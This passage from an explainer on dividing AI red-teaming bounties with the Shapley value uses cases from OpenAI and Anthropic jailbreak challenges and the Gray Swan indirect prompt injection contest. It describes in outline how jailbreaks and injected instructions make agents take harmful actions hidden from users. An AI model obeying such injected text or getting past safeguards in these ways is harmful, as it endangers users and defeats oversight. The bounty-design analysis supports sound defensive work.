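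The table compares these ways of valuing F2 and adds a case where Ana and Ben each found half of the flaw, so their reports are useful only together.

| How the company values F2 | Ana alone | Ben alone | Both | Ana receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price per finding | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Best report | $6,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
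| Confirmation bonus of $1,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Useful only together | $0 | $0 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The Shapley value pays two people who each found the whole flaw the same as two people who each found half of it. Leave-one-out payments would give each person nothing in the first case and $6,000 in the second, where both halves are needed.

### Two prizes for breaking the same model

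OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) included a prize for prompts that qualified only as a set. The challenge had ten questions about biological and chemical safety. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *bio bug bounty* for its ChatGPT agent offered the same two prizes.

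Suppose Ana can get answers to questions 1 to 5 and Ben to questions 6 to 10. Neither earns the $10,000 prize alone, so v({Ana}) = v({Ben}) = 0 and v({Ana, Ben}) = $10,000. Whoever arrives second adds the whole prize. Each is second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of $5,000, which is more than their stand-alone value of zero. In a coverage game, a player's Shapley value can't exceed their stand-alone value.

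The split would be the same if Ana had solved nine questions and Ben one, because the prize still depends on both of them. Someone who thinks Ana deserves more in that case is objecting to v rather than to the Shapley value. If the prize were instead $1,000 per question, with no requirement to finish the set, Ana would get $9,000 and Ben $1,000.

If Chloe also solves questions 6 to 10, a winning coalition needs Ana and at least one of Ben and Chloe. This is Shapley's glove market again, with Ana holding the scarce glove. Ana receives about $6,667, and Ben and Chloe receive about $1,667 each.

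Under OpenAI's rules, Ana and Ben would have had to enter as a team and agree on their own split. That may have been difficult for strangers, since a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, findings and communications. If a company ran the Shapley split itself, Ana and Ben would not need to find each other, because the company sees everyone's reports and can combine their halves.

The terms also allowed smaller awards for partial wins at OpenAI's discretion, so v({Ana}) was not necessarily zero, but nobody outside the company could know its value. If OpenAI had been willing to pay $2,000 for Ana's five answers and nothing for Ben's, the Shapley split of the $10,000 would have been $6,000 to Ana and $4,000 to Ben. A company using this rule would have to publish an amount for each partial result.

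The universal-jailbreak prize works differently because partial solutions do not combine. Two prompts that each get five answers cannot be combined into one prompt that gets ten. A coalition is therefore worth the full prize if at least one member has a universal jailbreak, and nothing otherwise. Ana and Ben, with five questions each, would be null players. If two people had the same universal jailbreak, they would split the prize equally, as with any other shared finding. Whether two different prompts count as the same finding is a separate question.

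By April 2026 OpenAI no longer offered the prize for several prompts. In July it raised the prize for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, and since 27 July that prize has covered only the newer model GPT-5.6. People with complementary partial solutions can now get only discretionary awards for partial wins.

### Measuring worth by retraining

A company could value a set of reports by measuring how much safer they make its model, instead of using a price list. This idea comes from data valuation, a branch of machine learning concerned with how much each training example is worth. In Data Shapley, the players are training examples and v(S) is the score of a model trained only on S. Data Banzhaf uses the same kind of v but replaces the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other players with equal weight.

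Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, applied this to red-teaming. Their players were ten types of attack rather than people, and v(S) was the measured safety of a model that they had defended with examples of the attacks in S. With red-teamers as the players, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Before the contest, the company fixes a starting safeguard, a training procedure, a set of secret test attacks, a set of harmless requests and a rate for converting scores into dollars.
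2. To value a coalition S, it trains a fresh copy of the safeguard on the reports of S alone and runs the tests. v(S) is the improvement over the starting safeguard, in dollars.
3. It draws a random order of the red-teamers, adds their reports one person at a time, retrains from the starting point after each addition, and records how much v rises.
4. It repeats this with new random orders and pays each person their average rise.

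The training procedure has to stay the same for every set of reports, so that differences in v come only from the reports. *Local Shapley* (2026) specifies the same condition for training data. The harmless requests are necessary because a safeguard that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave 80% of the weight to resisting attacks and 20% to answering harmless requests. Another company might reasonably choose 60% and 40%, which would change the payments.

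Twenty red-teamers form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions. If each takes an hour of training to value, one machine would need about 120 years to value them all. *Local Shapley* notes that finding even one player's exact value in a general game is #P-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of players grows. Estimating the shares from 200 random orders of the 20 people takes at most 4,000 training runs, or less than six months on one machine. The amounts in each order add up to v(N), so the company pays out the right total even if the individual shares are slightly off.

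The error in those shares shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders sampled. If the amount Ana adds has a standard deviation of $3,000 across orders, 100 orders leave a standard error of $300 in her payment, and 400 orders reduce it to $150. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) tests several common variants, including stratified sampling, which draws coalitions separately by size, and truncated sampling, which stops partway through an order once further additions barely change the score.

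Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of measurements further by training a second, small model to predict v(S) from a list of the members of S. For one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, they measured 300 of the 1,024 possible subsets of attack types. A predictor trained on 200 of these had an average error of about 0.067 on the other 100, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulated games with 20 players, for which they listed all 1,048,576 subsets, the same approach estimated Shapley values at least as well as existing methods, using hundreds of measured subsets instead of thousands or tens of thousands.

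That accuracy may be enough for research, but payments need to be more accurate. If the full scale were worth $100,000, an error of 0.067 would be $6,700 per coalition. Averaging would cancel some of this error, but people whose payments differ by a few hundred dollars could reasonably dispute who should get more.

Their results also show that this measure can differ greatly from severity. They ranked the ten attack types by how often each succeeded against an undefended model, Llama-3-8B, and by how much examples of each helped to defend it. The rank correlation was only 0.215. The most successful type worked 62% of the time but ranked seventh for usefulness, while a type that never succeeded ranked second. An ordinary bounty program would reject a report of this type as invalid because it exposed no flaw in the model, but a program that used the retraining measure would pay well for it.

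Adding reports may lower the score. In an experiment with Ministral-3-8B, the undefended model scored 0.196, the average with two randomly chosen attack types was 0.618, and the average with four was 0.534. Each average covers only five random subsets, so the drop could be due to chance. But the method allows v to fall when someone joins, and a red-teamer whose reports usually lower the score would have a negative Shapley value. The company can hardly charge that person, and if it pays them nothing, the payments to the others add up to more than v(N).

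Even the unit of measurement affects the split. Suppose 32% of the test attacks get through at first, 16% after training on Ana's reports, still 32% after training on Ben's, and 1% after training on both. Measured in percentage points, v is 16 for Ana, 0 for Ben and 31 for the pair. Their Shapley values are 23.5 and 7.5, so Ana would get about $7,580 of a $10,000 reward and Ben about $2,420. If v is instead the number of times the rate halves, it is 1, 0 and 5. The Shapley values are then 3 and 2, so Ana would get $6,000 and Ben $4,000. The split changes even though both units rank the safeguards in the same order. Diehl and Wilson found large shifts of this kind in real data when they took the square root of an error measure.

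Noise is another difficulty. When *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) adds errors to the examples that test the model, many training examples lose their positive values, and far fewer switch from negative to positive. Small coalitions are a particular problem because the gains from the first few examples are rapid and unstable, according to *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*. In a contest with 20 people, a quarter of the weight in a Shapley value falls on joining coalitions of four or fewer, compared with about 1% for the Banzhaf value. Diehl and Wilson found that Banzhaf rankings were much steadier than Shapley rankings when they changed the treatment of small coalitions, but about as unstable when they changed how they scored the model.

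Banzhaf values are steadier, but they need not add up to v(N). In the running example, they are $6,000 each for Ana and Ben and $7,000 for Chloe, which leaves $3,000 of the $22,000 unpaid.

Retraining seems more useful for learning which kinds of report improve a safeguard than for deciding what to pay individuals. It also applies only to some fixes. Zhou and colleagues note that v means little if the defence does not depend on the attacks in S, and a company that fixes a flaw by changing a few lines of code has nothing to retrain.

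### What S alone would have found

The value function should give the worth of the reports a coalition would have filed if it had competed alone. But the company sees only the contest in which everyone competed. When it values Ben by the reports he filed, it assumes he would have filed the same ones if Ana had not competed.

Suppose instead that the company patches F2 after Ana reports it and before Ben finds it. Ben moves on and finds F4, worth $3,000. The records list Ana as the only finder of F2 and Ben as the only finder of F4, so the formula pays them $6,000 and $3,000 for these two flaws. Yet without Ana, Ben would have found F2 and might never have looked for F4. If he hadn't, either of them alone would have found $6,000 worth of flaws, and together they found $9,000 worth. The Shapley value of this game is therefore $4,500 each.

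A fast patch protects users, but it also prevents the duplicate reports that would have shown who else could find the flaw. Atefi and colleagues point out that hunters have more time to rediscover a flaw when the patch takes longer. In Chromium, flaws in development versions took 12 days to fix on average, and hunters rediscovered 4% of them. Flaws in stable releases took an average of 81 days, and hunters rediscovered 9%. Stable releases also had more than six times as many outside reporters, so patching time probably explains only part of the difference.

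Red-teamers also react to each other directly. Someone who reads a published report may look for variants of the flaw, and someone who hears that the prize is gone may stop searching. Retraining can measure what a safeguard would have learned from Ben's actual reports, but it can't show which reports Ben would have written without Ana.

The company could reduce the problem by leaving the model unchanged during the contest and keeping all reports secret until the end, so that nobody could react to a patch or to another person's report. How hard people search would still depend on how many rivals they expect. This is feasible for an unreleased safeguard, but it would be irresponsible to leave a serious flaw open in a live product just to improve the payment calculation. Leaving the model unchanged also makes the test less realistic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calls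 for red-teamers to face rapid patching, as real attackers would.

For most programmes, the practical choice is probably to define v(S) as the worth of the reports that members of S actually filed, and to say so in the rules. Red-teamers could then check their payments, but the company could no longer claim to be paying each person for what would have changed if they had not taken part.

### Shapley payments for fixing flaws

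Rass and Pinzger designed a similar scheme for the developers who fix security problems. The company lists threats, the measures that would counter each one, and tests that show whether a developer has implemented a measure correctly. The value of a group S is the fraction of the items on this list that its members have dealt with. The Shapley value then determines each developer's share of a bonus.

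Rass and Pinzger's setting has an advantage over a bounty. A code repository records who made every change, so the company can partly reconstruct what each group did. To value a group S, the company goes back to an earlier version of the program, adds only the changes by members of S, rebuilds it and runs the tests again. Some of these partial versions may not run, but they accept this because two changes may be useless separately and effective together. In one of their examples, two developers each supply part of a security feature and split the credit equally. The company still can't tell whether a colleague would have made a missing change if its author had been away.

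The paper also works through a hypothetical case in which Alice, Bob and Carol fix three real vulnerabilities in a program and share $21,259, which is 1% of the lowest estimated loss. Alice can fix one vulnerability alone, and the other two need collaboration. The paper's table gives the whole team a value of 3, but the printed Shapley values add up to 2. With a team value of 3, the correct values are 3/2 for Alice, 1/2 for Bob and 1 for Carol. Bob would then receive about $3,540 instead of $1,772, and Alice about $10,630 instead of $12,401. The formula gives the printed figures if the team's value is 2, so one wrong entry in v halved Bob's pay.

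In their 2026 study, Rass and colleagues dropped individual payments and gave every member of a team the same bonus. They argued that linking a fix to one person is much harder than linking it to a team, because several developers may work on a fix that only one submits, and merging changes can alter the recorded author. They also wanted to avoid competition within teams. In a software course with 84 students in 14 teams, they tied the bonus either to security scans or to general code quality. The median number of security issues per line of code was 0.05 in the teams with the security bonus and 0.08 in the others, a statistically significant difference. The experiment did not include individual Shapley payments, so it can't show whether they would have worked better.

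Rass and Pinzger's worry about attribution matters less for a bounty, where each report arrives under somebody's name. But the developers they describe work from a list of threats the company drew up beforehand, while red-teamers look for flaws not yet on any list. The company can therefore fix its pricing rule in advance, but not the prices of particular findings.

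## When two jailbreaks count as the same finding

The Shapley formula takes a list of findings as input, so someone first has to decide which reports describe the same flaw. For jailbreaks, this decision can affect the payments more than the choice of rule for splitting the bounty does.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each report one jailbreak and the company pays $6,000 per finding. Ana and Ben used the same technique. Ana and Chloe got answers on the same harmful topic. Ben and Chloe attacked the same model, while Ana attacked an older version. All three got past the same filter, but their prompts were all worded differently.

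| Reports are the same finding if they share | Findings | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 3 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| Technique | 2 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Harmful topic | 2 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Model | 2 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Safeguard defeated | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms, because the axioms apply to whatever v the grouping produces. But the total payout is three times as large in the top row as in the bottom one. Earlier, splitting F1 into two findings changed nobody's payment, but here the groupings put different people together, and each extra finding costs the company another $6,000.

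### One fix, one finding

Code4rena, which runs software bounty contests where many auditors examine the same code, has a usable test for duplicates. Under its *Judging criteria*, two reports are duplicates if a reasonable fix for the root cause of one would also make the other unexploitable. The finders then share the award. If their reports show different consequences of the same root cause, the judges score the finding by the most serious consequence and can give partial credit to reports that missed it.

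Bugcrowd applies much the same test, and in its examples the number of findings depends heavily on the code. Ten places where an attacker can insert commands into a database query usually need ten fixes, so they count as ten findings. Fifty pages with no protection against forged requests are often a single finding, because the company may be able to protect them all with one change. But if 45 of the 50 pages are already protected, the other five count as five findings.

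Comparing reports by their surface features works less well. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), AI models looked for flaws in the core of the Windows operating system. In 15 of 38 cases where a model reproduced a defect that another model had found, the crash record listed different running functions. Matching reports by that record would have counted those 15 as new flaws. The study's three AI judges, which read the reports themselves, identified all the duplicates in the test.

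The one-fix test also leaves the company some room to choose how broad a fix to make. According to Anthropic's HackerOne policy, the company is working on a broad fix for flaws that bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic still welcomes reports of these flaws, but it will probably close them as duplicates if the project will fix them. That makes sense if the company intends to do the work once, but it also has fewer findings to pay for when it chooses a broader fix.

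### Why jailbreaks are harder to group

A jailbreak may have no single fix. A filter trained on Ana's jailbreak may also stop Ben's, or stop it only some of the time. A very narrow fix would block only Ana's exact words. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect publicly known prompts to work less well when copied word for word, because AI companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new versions that kept the underlying mechanism. If blocking the exact wording counted as the fix, every rewrite of this kind would be a new finding. Code4rena avoids this by requiring a reasonable fix, but there is no agreed standard for what that means for a language model.

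Bugcrowd deals with a similar problem in software. A company can often block attacks on all ten database flaws with one filtering rule, but Bugcrowd doesn't count this as a single fix, because the flaws remain in the code and people will eventually find a way around the filter. That reasoning is hard to apply to jailbreaks, because filters are one of the main safeguards against them and there may be no faulty line of code to repair.

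Some companies exclude jailbreaks from their standing programmes. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that excludes jailbreaks, though it periodically runs private campaigns for some of them. OpenAI may reward flaws outside the bounty's listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Google also excludes jailbreaks from its AI reward programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, because it doesn't think a bounty is the right format for problems with a model's content. Neither company gives duplicates as a reason, but the one-fix test can't group flaws that have no discrete fix.

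### Identical text in the Gray Swan competition

The simplest alternative is to compare the text of the reports. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a three-week competition on the platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants hid instructions in material an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing this to its user. The competition covered 13 models and 41 scenarios and offered $40,000 in prizes.

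For their analysis, Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack as a duplicate only if it had the same MD5 hash as another attack on the same model and scenario. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and changing one character of the text almost always changes the hash. Removing duplicates left 8,648 successful attacks from 464 participants.

This figure counts different texts, not different flaws. If each combination of model and scenario were one finding, there could be at most 533. The researchers also used AI models to label the strategies behind every attempt, then reduced the resulting list to 27. The average attempt used about four of these, so strategies don't sort the attacks into separate groups. Dziemian and colleagues note that some participants may have used a single strategy repeatedly, but they left such duplicates in because they weren't sure how to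 remove them.

The researchers also looked for attacks with very similar wording. They used a language model to turn each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked any two that scored above 0.8 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Five of the linked groups spanned at least three scenarios, and they contained 117 attacks in total. The largest had 63 attacks that differed only slightly and together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In four of the groups, one person had written all the attacks. Nine people contributed to the fifth, which had 19 attacks.

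At $100 per finding, the person with 63 near-copies would receive $6,300 if each text counted separately and $100 if they counted as one. Grouping them would save the company money without changing anyone else's payment. The fifth group is closer to Ana and Ben's situation. Its 19 texts would earn $1,900 in total as separate findings, but as one finding they would earn $100, or about $11 for each of the nine people.

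The five groups probably understate the overlap, since the search left out near-copies that appeared in only one or two scenarios and attacks that expressed the same idea in very different words. Grouping by the 27 strategies would probably overstate it, because attacks that share a strategy can look different and might need different fixes. The number of distinct findings is probably somewhere in between, but the competition data aren't enough to determine where.

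Counting each model separately is easier to defend, because each developer has to fix its own model. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that some families of attacks often worked across models, potentially because the models share underlying weaknesses, so one could call such an attack a single finding with one root cause. Still, if an attack breaks three companies' models, it seems fair for all three to pay, and additivity lets each company treat its own model as a separate game.

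These choices now involve more money. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

### Anthropic's 2025 demonstration

A company can also group reports by what the jailbreaks achieved, regardless of how they worked. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past new safeguards on one of its Claude models. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days after it opened, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

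Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and that four teams passed every level, none before the sixth day. One team had a universal jailbreak. Another team's jailbreak was borderline because the team had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and make significant changes for some of the others. Anthropic decided that the other two were not universal.

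Under these prizes, all four teams have the same $10,000 finding, however different their methods were. A coalition is worth $10,000 if it includes a team that passed all eight levels, plus $20,000 if it includes a team with a universal jailbreak. The Shapley value splits the $10,000 equally among the four teams and gives the whole $20,000 to the team with the universal jailbreak. That team receives $22,500, and the others receive $2,500 each.

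If the borderline jailbreak also counts as universal, two teams share the $20,000. The company could instead treat the borderline jailbreak as worth half of the universal prize. The two teams would then split the first $10,000, and the team with the clear universal jailbreak would keep the other $10,000.

| Team | Announced prizes | Shapley, one universal | Shapley, borderline worth half | Shapley, two universal |
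|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | $20,000 | $22,500 | $17,500 | $12,500 |
| Borderline jailbreak | $0 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $12,500 |
| First to pass all eight | $10,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Fourth team | $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Total | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

So one judgement about one jailbreak moves $10,000 from one team to another, and the axioms don't help in making that judgement. Under the announced prizes, it would have mattered only if the borderline team had finished before the other team.

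The wording of a prize also affects the split. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the $10,000 as a prize for passing the levels "with different jailbreaks". Read strictly, this excludes the team with the universal jailbreak. That team would receive $20,000, and the other three would split the $10,000, getting about $3,333 each.

The threshold for a universal jailbreak also varies. When Anthropic announced an invite-only bounty, it required answers to a set number of harmful questions. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of the questions in one subject area. Under a 75% threshold, passing six of Anthropic's eight levels would be enough, and more people might have had a claim to the $20,000.

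Anthropic paid $55,000 in total: the two announced prizes, worth $30,000, plus $25,000 for the other two teams in recognition of the effort behind their jailbreaks. A Shapley split of the announced prizes would have paid only $30,000, because the efficiency property requires the shares to add up to the amount being divided. Treating each team's jailbreak as a separate $10,000 finding, with the universal prize on top, would have brought the total to $60,000. Anthropic's spending was therefore closer to treating the four jailbreaks as different findings than to treating them as duplicates.

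That may be a reasonable view of what Anthropic learned, since HackerOne says the diversity of techniques helped strengthen Claude's protections. But Anthropic decided on the extra money after seeing the results, so nobody could have counted on it when choosing whether to take part. Although Anthropic paid nearly twice the announced total, the team with the universal jailbreak still received $2,500 less than it would have under the Shapley split with one universal jailbreak.

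Grouping matters much less when hardly anyone succeeds, because a single finding from a single source leaves nothing to group or divide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in a later version of these safeguards, after about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts.

### Partial similarity

Many pairs of jailbreaks are neither clearly the same nor clearly different, but a similarity threshold classifies every pair as one or the other. If Ana's jailbreak resembles Ben's and Ben's resembles Chloe's, linking similar pairs puts all three in one group, even if Ana's and Chloe's have little in common.

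Some contests use a graded measure instead. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which five university teams built automated attackers and five built defended coding assistants. The organisers scaled each attacker's success rate by the diversity of its successful attacks, so that a team couldn't raise its score by repeating one attack. This doesn't deal with duplicates between teams, so two teams with the same varied set of attacks would both get full credit.

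Timm and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a combination of building blocks. To measure how similar two jailbreaks are, they leave out any block that every jailbreak in the set uses, then divide the number of blocks the two share by the total number of distinct blocks in the pair. Suppose Ana's jailbreak uses blocks 1, 2 and 3, and Ben's uses 2, 3 and 4. They share two of four blocks, so their similarity is 0.5.

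Timm and colleagues then estimate how many distinct jailbreaks a set effectively contains. For m equally reliable jailbreaks, the effective number is

m² / Σ ρᵤᵥ

where ρᵤᵥ is the similarity between jailbreaks u and v, and the sum runs over every ordered pair, including each jailbreak paired with itself. For Ana and Ben this gives 4 / (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or about 1.33. At $6,000 per distinct jailbreak, their reports are worth $8,000 together, and each receives $4,000. That is between the $3,000 each would get for identical jailbreaks and the $6,000 for unrelated ones.

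This compromise fails with three people. Suppose Chloe's jailbreak has nothing in common with Ana's, so the two count as two distinct jailbreaks worth $12,000. Ben then reports the same jailbreak as Ana. The effective number *falls* from 2 to 1.8, and the total drops to $10,800. Ana and Ben receive $2,600 each and Chloe $5,600, so Chloe loses $400 because two other people found the same thing. Timm and colleagues use the measure to estimate how much an attacker would spend to find a working jailbreak, and it may suit that purpose well. But it is a poor value function, because a duplicate should leave v unchanged.

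Pricing the building blocks directly avoids this. Ana and Ben have four different blocks between them, two of which they share. If each block is worth $2,000, each person gets $2,000 for their unshared block and $1,000 for each shared one, which again comes to $4,000 each. A copy of Ana's jailbreak would add no new blocks, so Chloe's payment would stay at $6,000.

The main weakness of this method is that a red-teamer could pad a jailbreak with useless blocks to collect more money. Timm and colleagues found that randomly assembled jailbreaks included many blocks that made no difference to success or even reduced it. The company could prevent padding by removing each block in turn and paying only for those the jailbreak needed. Blocks that work only in combination would also be hard to price separately.

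A company could test overlap by updating its safeguard with Ana's report alone and then retrying Ben's jailbreak. If an update from Ana's report stops both jailbreaks but an update from Ben's stops only his own, Ana's report covers everything in Ben's and something more. The company could then split the payment for the shared part equally and pay Ana alone for the rest. The test would need many trials, because when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time even though nobody had fixed anything.

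### Who decides, and who can appeal

At Code4rena, judges decide which reports are duplicates after considering the views of the sponsor, the company whose code is under review. After the preliminary results, the sponsor and certified participants have 48 hours to raise concerns, including duplicates the judges missed, before the decision becomes final.

An appeal affects more people under a Shapley split than under a first-report rule. In Anthropic's demonstration, an automated grader decided whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later regraded the entries of two people who had passed level seven but not level eight. Neither became a winner. If one had, five teams would have shared the $10,000, and each share would have fallen from $2,500 to $2,000. Under the announced prizes, a late pass without a universal jailbreak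 would have changed nobody else's prize. A company that uses the Shapley value therefore has to settle every appeal before it can make any final payments.

Grading errors also move money between red-teamers. The automated evaluator that Timm and colleagues used missed about 24% of the responses that people had judged successful jailbreaks. If a grader wrongly rejected Ben's report of a shared finding, his share would go to the other finders, who would have no reason to complain.

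The company benefits from grouping reports broadly, because it pays once per finding. Red-teamers would prefer narrow groups, so that each shares the bounty with as few people as possible. An independent judge could help, but red-teamers also need enough information to challenge a decision. Providing it is difficult, because showing Ana the reports in her group would give her other people's working jailbreaks. The company could instead tell her how many people were in the group and let an outside reviewer compare the reports. She could then check how the bounty was divided, but she would have to trust the reviewer about the grouping.

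### Disguising a duplicate

Any test that depends on appearance gives red-teamers a reason to make a known jailbreak look new. If Ana passed off her report of F1 as a new flaw, she would receive $12,000 for it instead of $4,000. If Ben and Chloe did the same, the company would pay $36,000 for one flaw.

The first-report rule also gives red-teamers a reason to disguise duplicates, and the reason is stronger for late reporters than under the Shapley split. Someone who expects to be third gains the full $12,000 by disguising the finding, compared with $8,000 under the Shapley split. But a red-teamer who is confident of being first gains nothing from a disguise under the first-report rule, while under the Shapley split everyone who expects to share a finding does.

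Many different jailbreaks can exploit the same flaw. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks that can form more than 100 million different jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, the weakest model they tested, their toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for about $58. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal on that model, but the researchers concluded that the experts were exploiting the same weak points as a random search, not finding different kinds of vulnerability. A bounty that paid for each text would owe 385 rewards for what may be a handful of flaws. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem is probably worst for models with weak safeguards.

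Broader groups make it harder to pass off a reworded jailbreak as a separate finding, but they may also underpay people who find something new. If every jailbreak that gets past a filter counts as one finding, a red-teamer with a completely different method gets the same share as someone who changed a few words. Grouping by outcome, as in Anthropic's demonstration, has the same drawback, but rewording a jailbreak doesn't create another prize. For a contest with a fixed set of questions, outcome seems a better basis for payment than similarity of wording, and the company could offer a separate award, announced in advance, for methods it hadn't seen before.

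## Paying the first finder or averaging over all orders

Once the company has decided which reports describe the same finding, it can pay the first finder or divide the money among everyone who reported it. Both rules pay finders their marginal contributions. The first-report rule, which Anthropic uses for ordinary software flaws, calculates these from the actual filing order, while the Shapley value averages them over every possible order.

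### What a single order pays

Let P be the set of people who filed before red-teamer i. The first-report rule pays i for every finding that nobody in P had already reported. In a coverage game, this is exactly the amount by which i raises the worth of the coalition:

payment to i = v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)

For any fixed order of filing, this rule meets every axiom except symmetry.

In the running example, Ana receives $18,000 in two of the six possible orders, $6,000 in one, and nothing in the other three. Her mean payment is $7,000, though she doesn't receive that amount in any order, and the standard deviation is about $8,060. Chloe receives $4,000 in four orders and $16,000 in two, with a mean of $8,000 and a standard deviation of about $5,660. Her payment varies less because she is paid for F3 in every order.

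The Shapley split pays each person their average payout over all reporting orders, so their pay doesn't depend on who reports first. The company pays $22,000 under either rule, so here the first-report rule makes the red-teamers' pay riskier without saving the company any money.

In practice people don't file everything at once. Ana might be first with F2 and last with F1, and the company would apply the first-report rule to each finding separately. If the two orders are independent, she wins F1 with probability 1/3 and F2 with probability 1/2. Her mean payout is still $7,000, but the standard deviation falls to about $6,400 and her chance of getting nothing falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

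When only the first finder is paid, luck matters less over many findings. A hunter with a hundred $1,000 findings, each also found by one equally fast rival, would expect $50,000 with a standard deviation of $5,000. Luck can't average out for someone who enters a single contest for one universal jailbreak, so the choice of rule probably matters most for jailbreak prizes.

### Paying people as they arrive

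A standing bounty programme has no date on which everyone has reported, and people want their money soon after they file. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games*, study this problem in what they call online cooperative games. Players arrive one at a time. After each arrival, the rule has to divide all the value created so far, without knowing who will come next. They want a rule with three properties:

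- Online individual rationality. Nobody's total payment falls when someone else arrives.
- An incentive for early arrival. If everyone else's order stays the same, a player never earns more by arriving later.
- Shapley-fairness. A player's payment, averaged over all orders of arrival, equals their Shapley value.

The company could recalculate the Shapley value each time someone files. Nobody would gain by waiting, because the final payments don't depend on the order of filing, but people who filed earlier may have to give money back. If Ana files first, she gets $18,000. Her share drops to $9,000 when Ben files the same two findings and to $7,000 when Chloe files, so she would have to return $11,000.

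The other approach is to pay each player their marginal contribution on arrival and nothing afterwards, which in a coverage game is the first-report rule. It is Shapley-fair by definition, and nobody has to return anything. Ge and colleagues prove that it gives players an incentive to arrive early exactly when v is submodular. In a submodular game, a player who waits joins a larger coalition and can't add more to it than they would have added to the smaller one. Coverage games are submodular, so the first-report rule has all three properties.

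Paying the first finder works badly when a prize needs several people's results. OpenAI once offered $10,000 for answering ten questions with several prompts. Suppose again that Ana can answer questions 1 to 5 and Ben 6 to 10. Whoever files second completes the set and takes the whole prize, so each would rather wait for the other to file, and OpenAI might receive nothing.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule for games with a single prize, which they call Rewarding the First Critical Player. It has three steps:

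1. Wait until somebody's arrival wins the prize.
2. Among the people present at that moment, find everyone without whom the prize would not have been won. These are the critical players.
3. Give the whole prize to the critical player who arrived first.

If Ana files before Ben, both are critical when he completes the set, and Ana gets the $10,000. Both now have a reason to file early. Over the two possible orders, each averages $5,000, which is their Shapley value.

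If Chloe can also answer questions 6 to 10, the rule can reward Ana for waiting. Suppose they file in the order Ben, Ana, Chloe. When Ana completes the set, she and Ben are both critical, and Ben gets the money because he came first. But if Ana waits until Chloe has filed, the company needs only one of Ben and Chloe, so Ana is the only critical player and takes the full $10,000. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule has all three properties in games like this, where a player who is worth nothing alone can become the only critical player.

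If the company applies the new rule to each finding in a coverage game, it treats duplicates just as the first-report rule does. Each finding is then a game with a single prize, which the first finder wins on arrival. Nobody else present has found the flaw at that point, so the first finder is the only critical player and gets the whole prize.

### Why later finders get nothing

An average over all orders may not reassure someone who takes part only once. Ge, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games*, object to the earlier rule because only one order ever happens, and an important player may get nothing in it. They look for the rule that minimizes the expected sum of squared differences between each player's payment and Shapley value.

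They propose Egalitarian Value-Sharing, which divides the prize equally among all the critical players unless the person who completes the prize could have gained by waiting. In that case, the rule limits that person's share to what they would have received by arriving earlier. Ana and Ben, who each have half of the answers, would get $5,000 each in either order. The same paper also describes versions that give more to critical players who arrive earlier, with the 2024 rule as the extreme case.

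None of this helps Ben when his report duplicates Ana's. The 2025 paper proves that if a rule with online individual rationality and Shapley-fairness must work in every game where the three properties are compatible, it can pay only critical players. Ben is never critical to F2 once Ana has reported it.

Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025) drop Shapley-fairness in *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* and look for rules that give people reasons to join and to stay. Even without Shapley-fairness, a duplicate earns nothing if the company pays out in full at every stage and never takes money back. Before Ben files, the company has paid v(S) to the people in S. His report adds nothing, so the total payout must still be v(S), and since nobody else's payment has fallen, there is nothing left for Ben.

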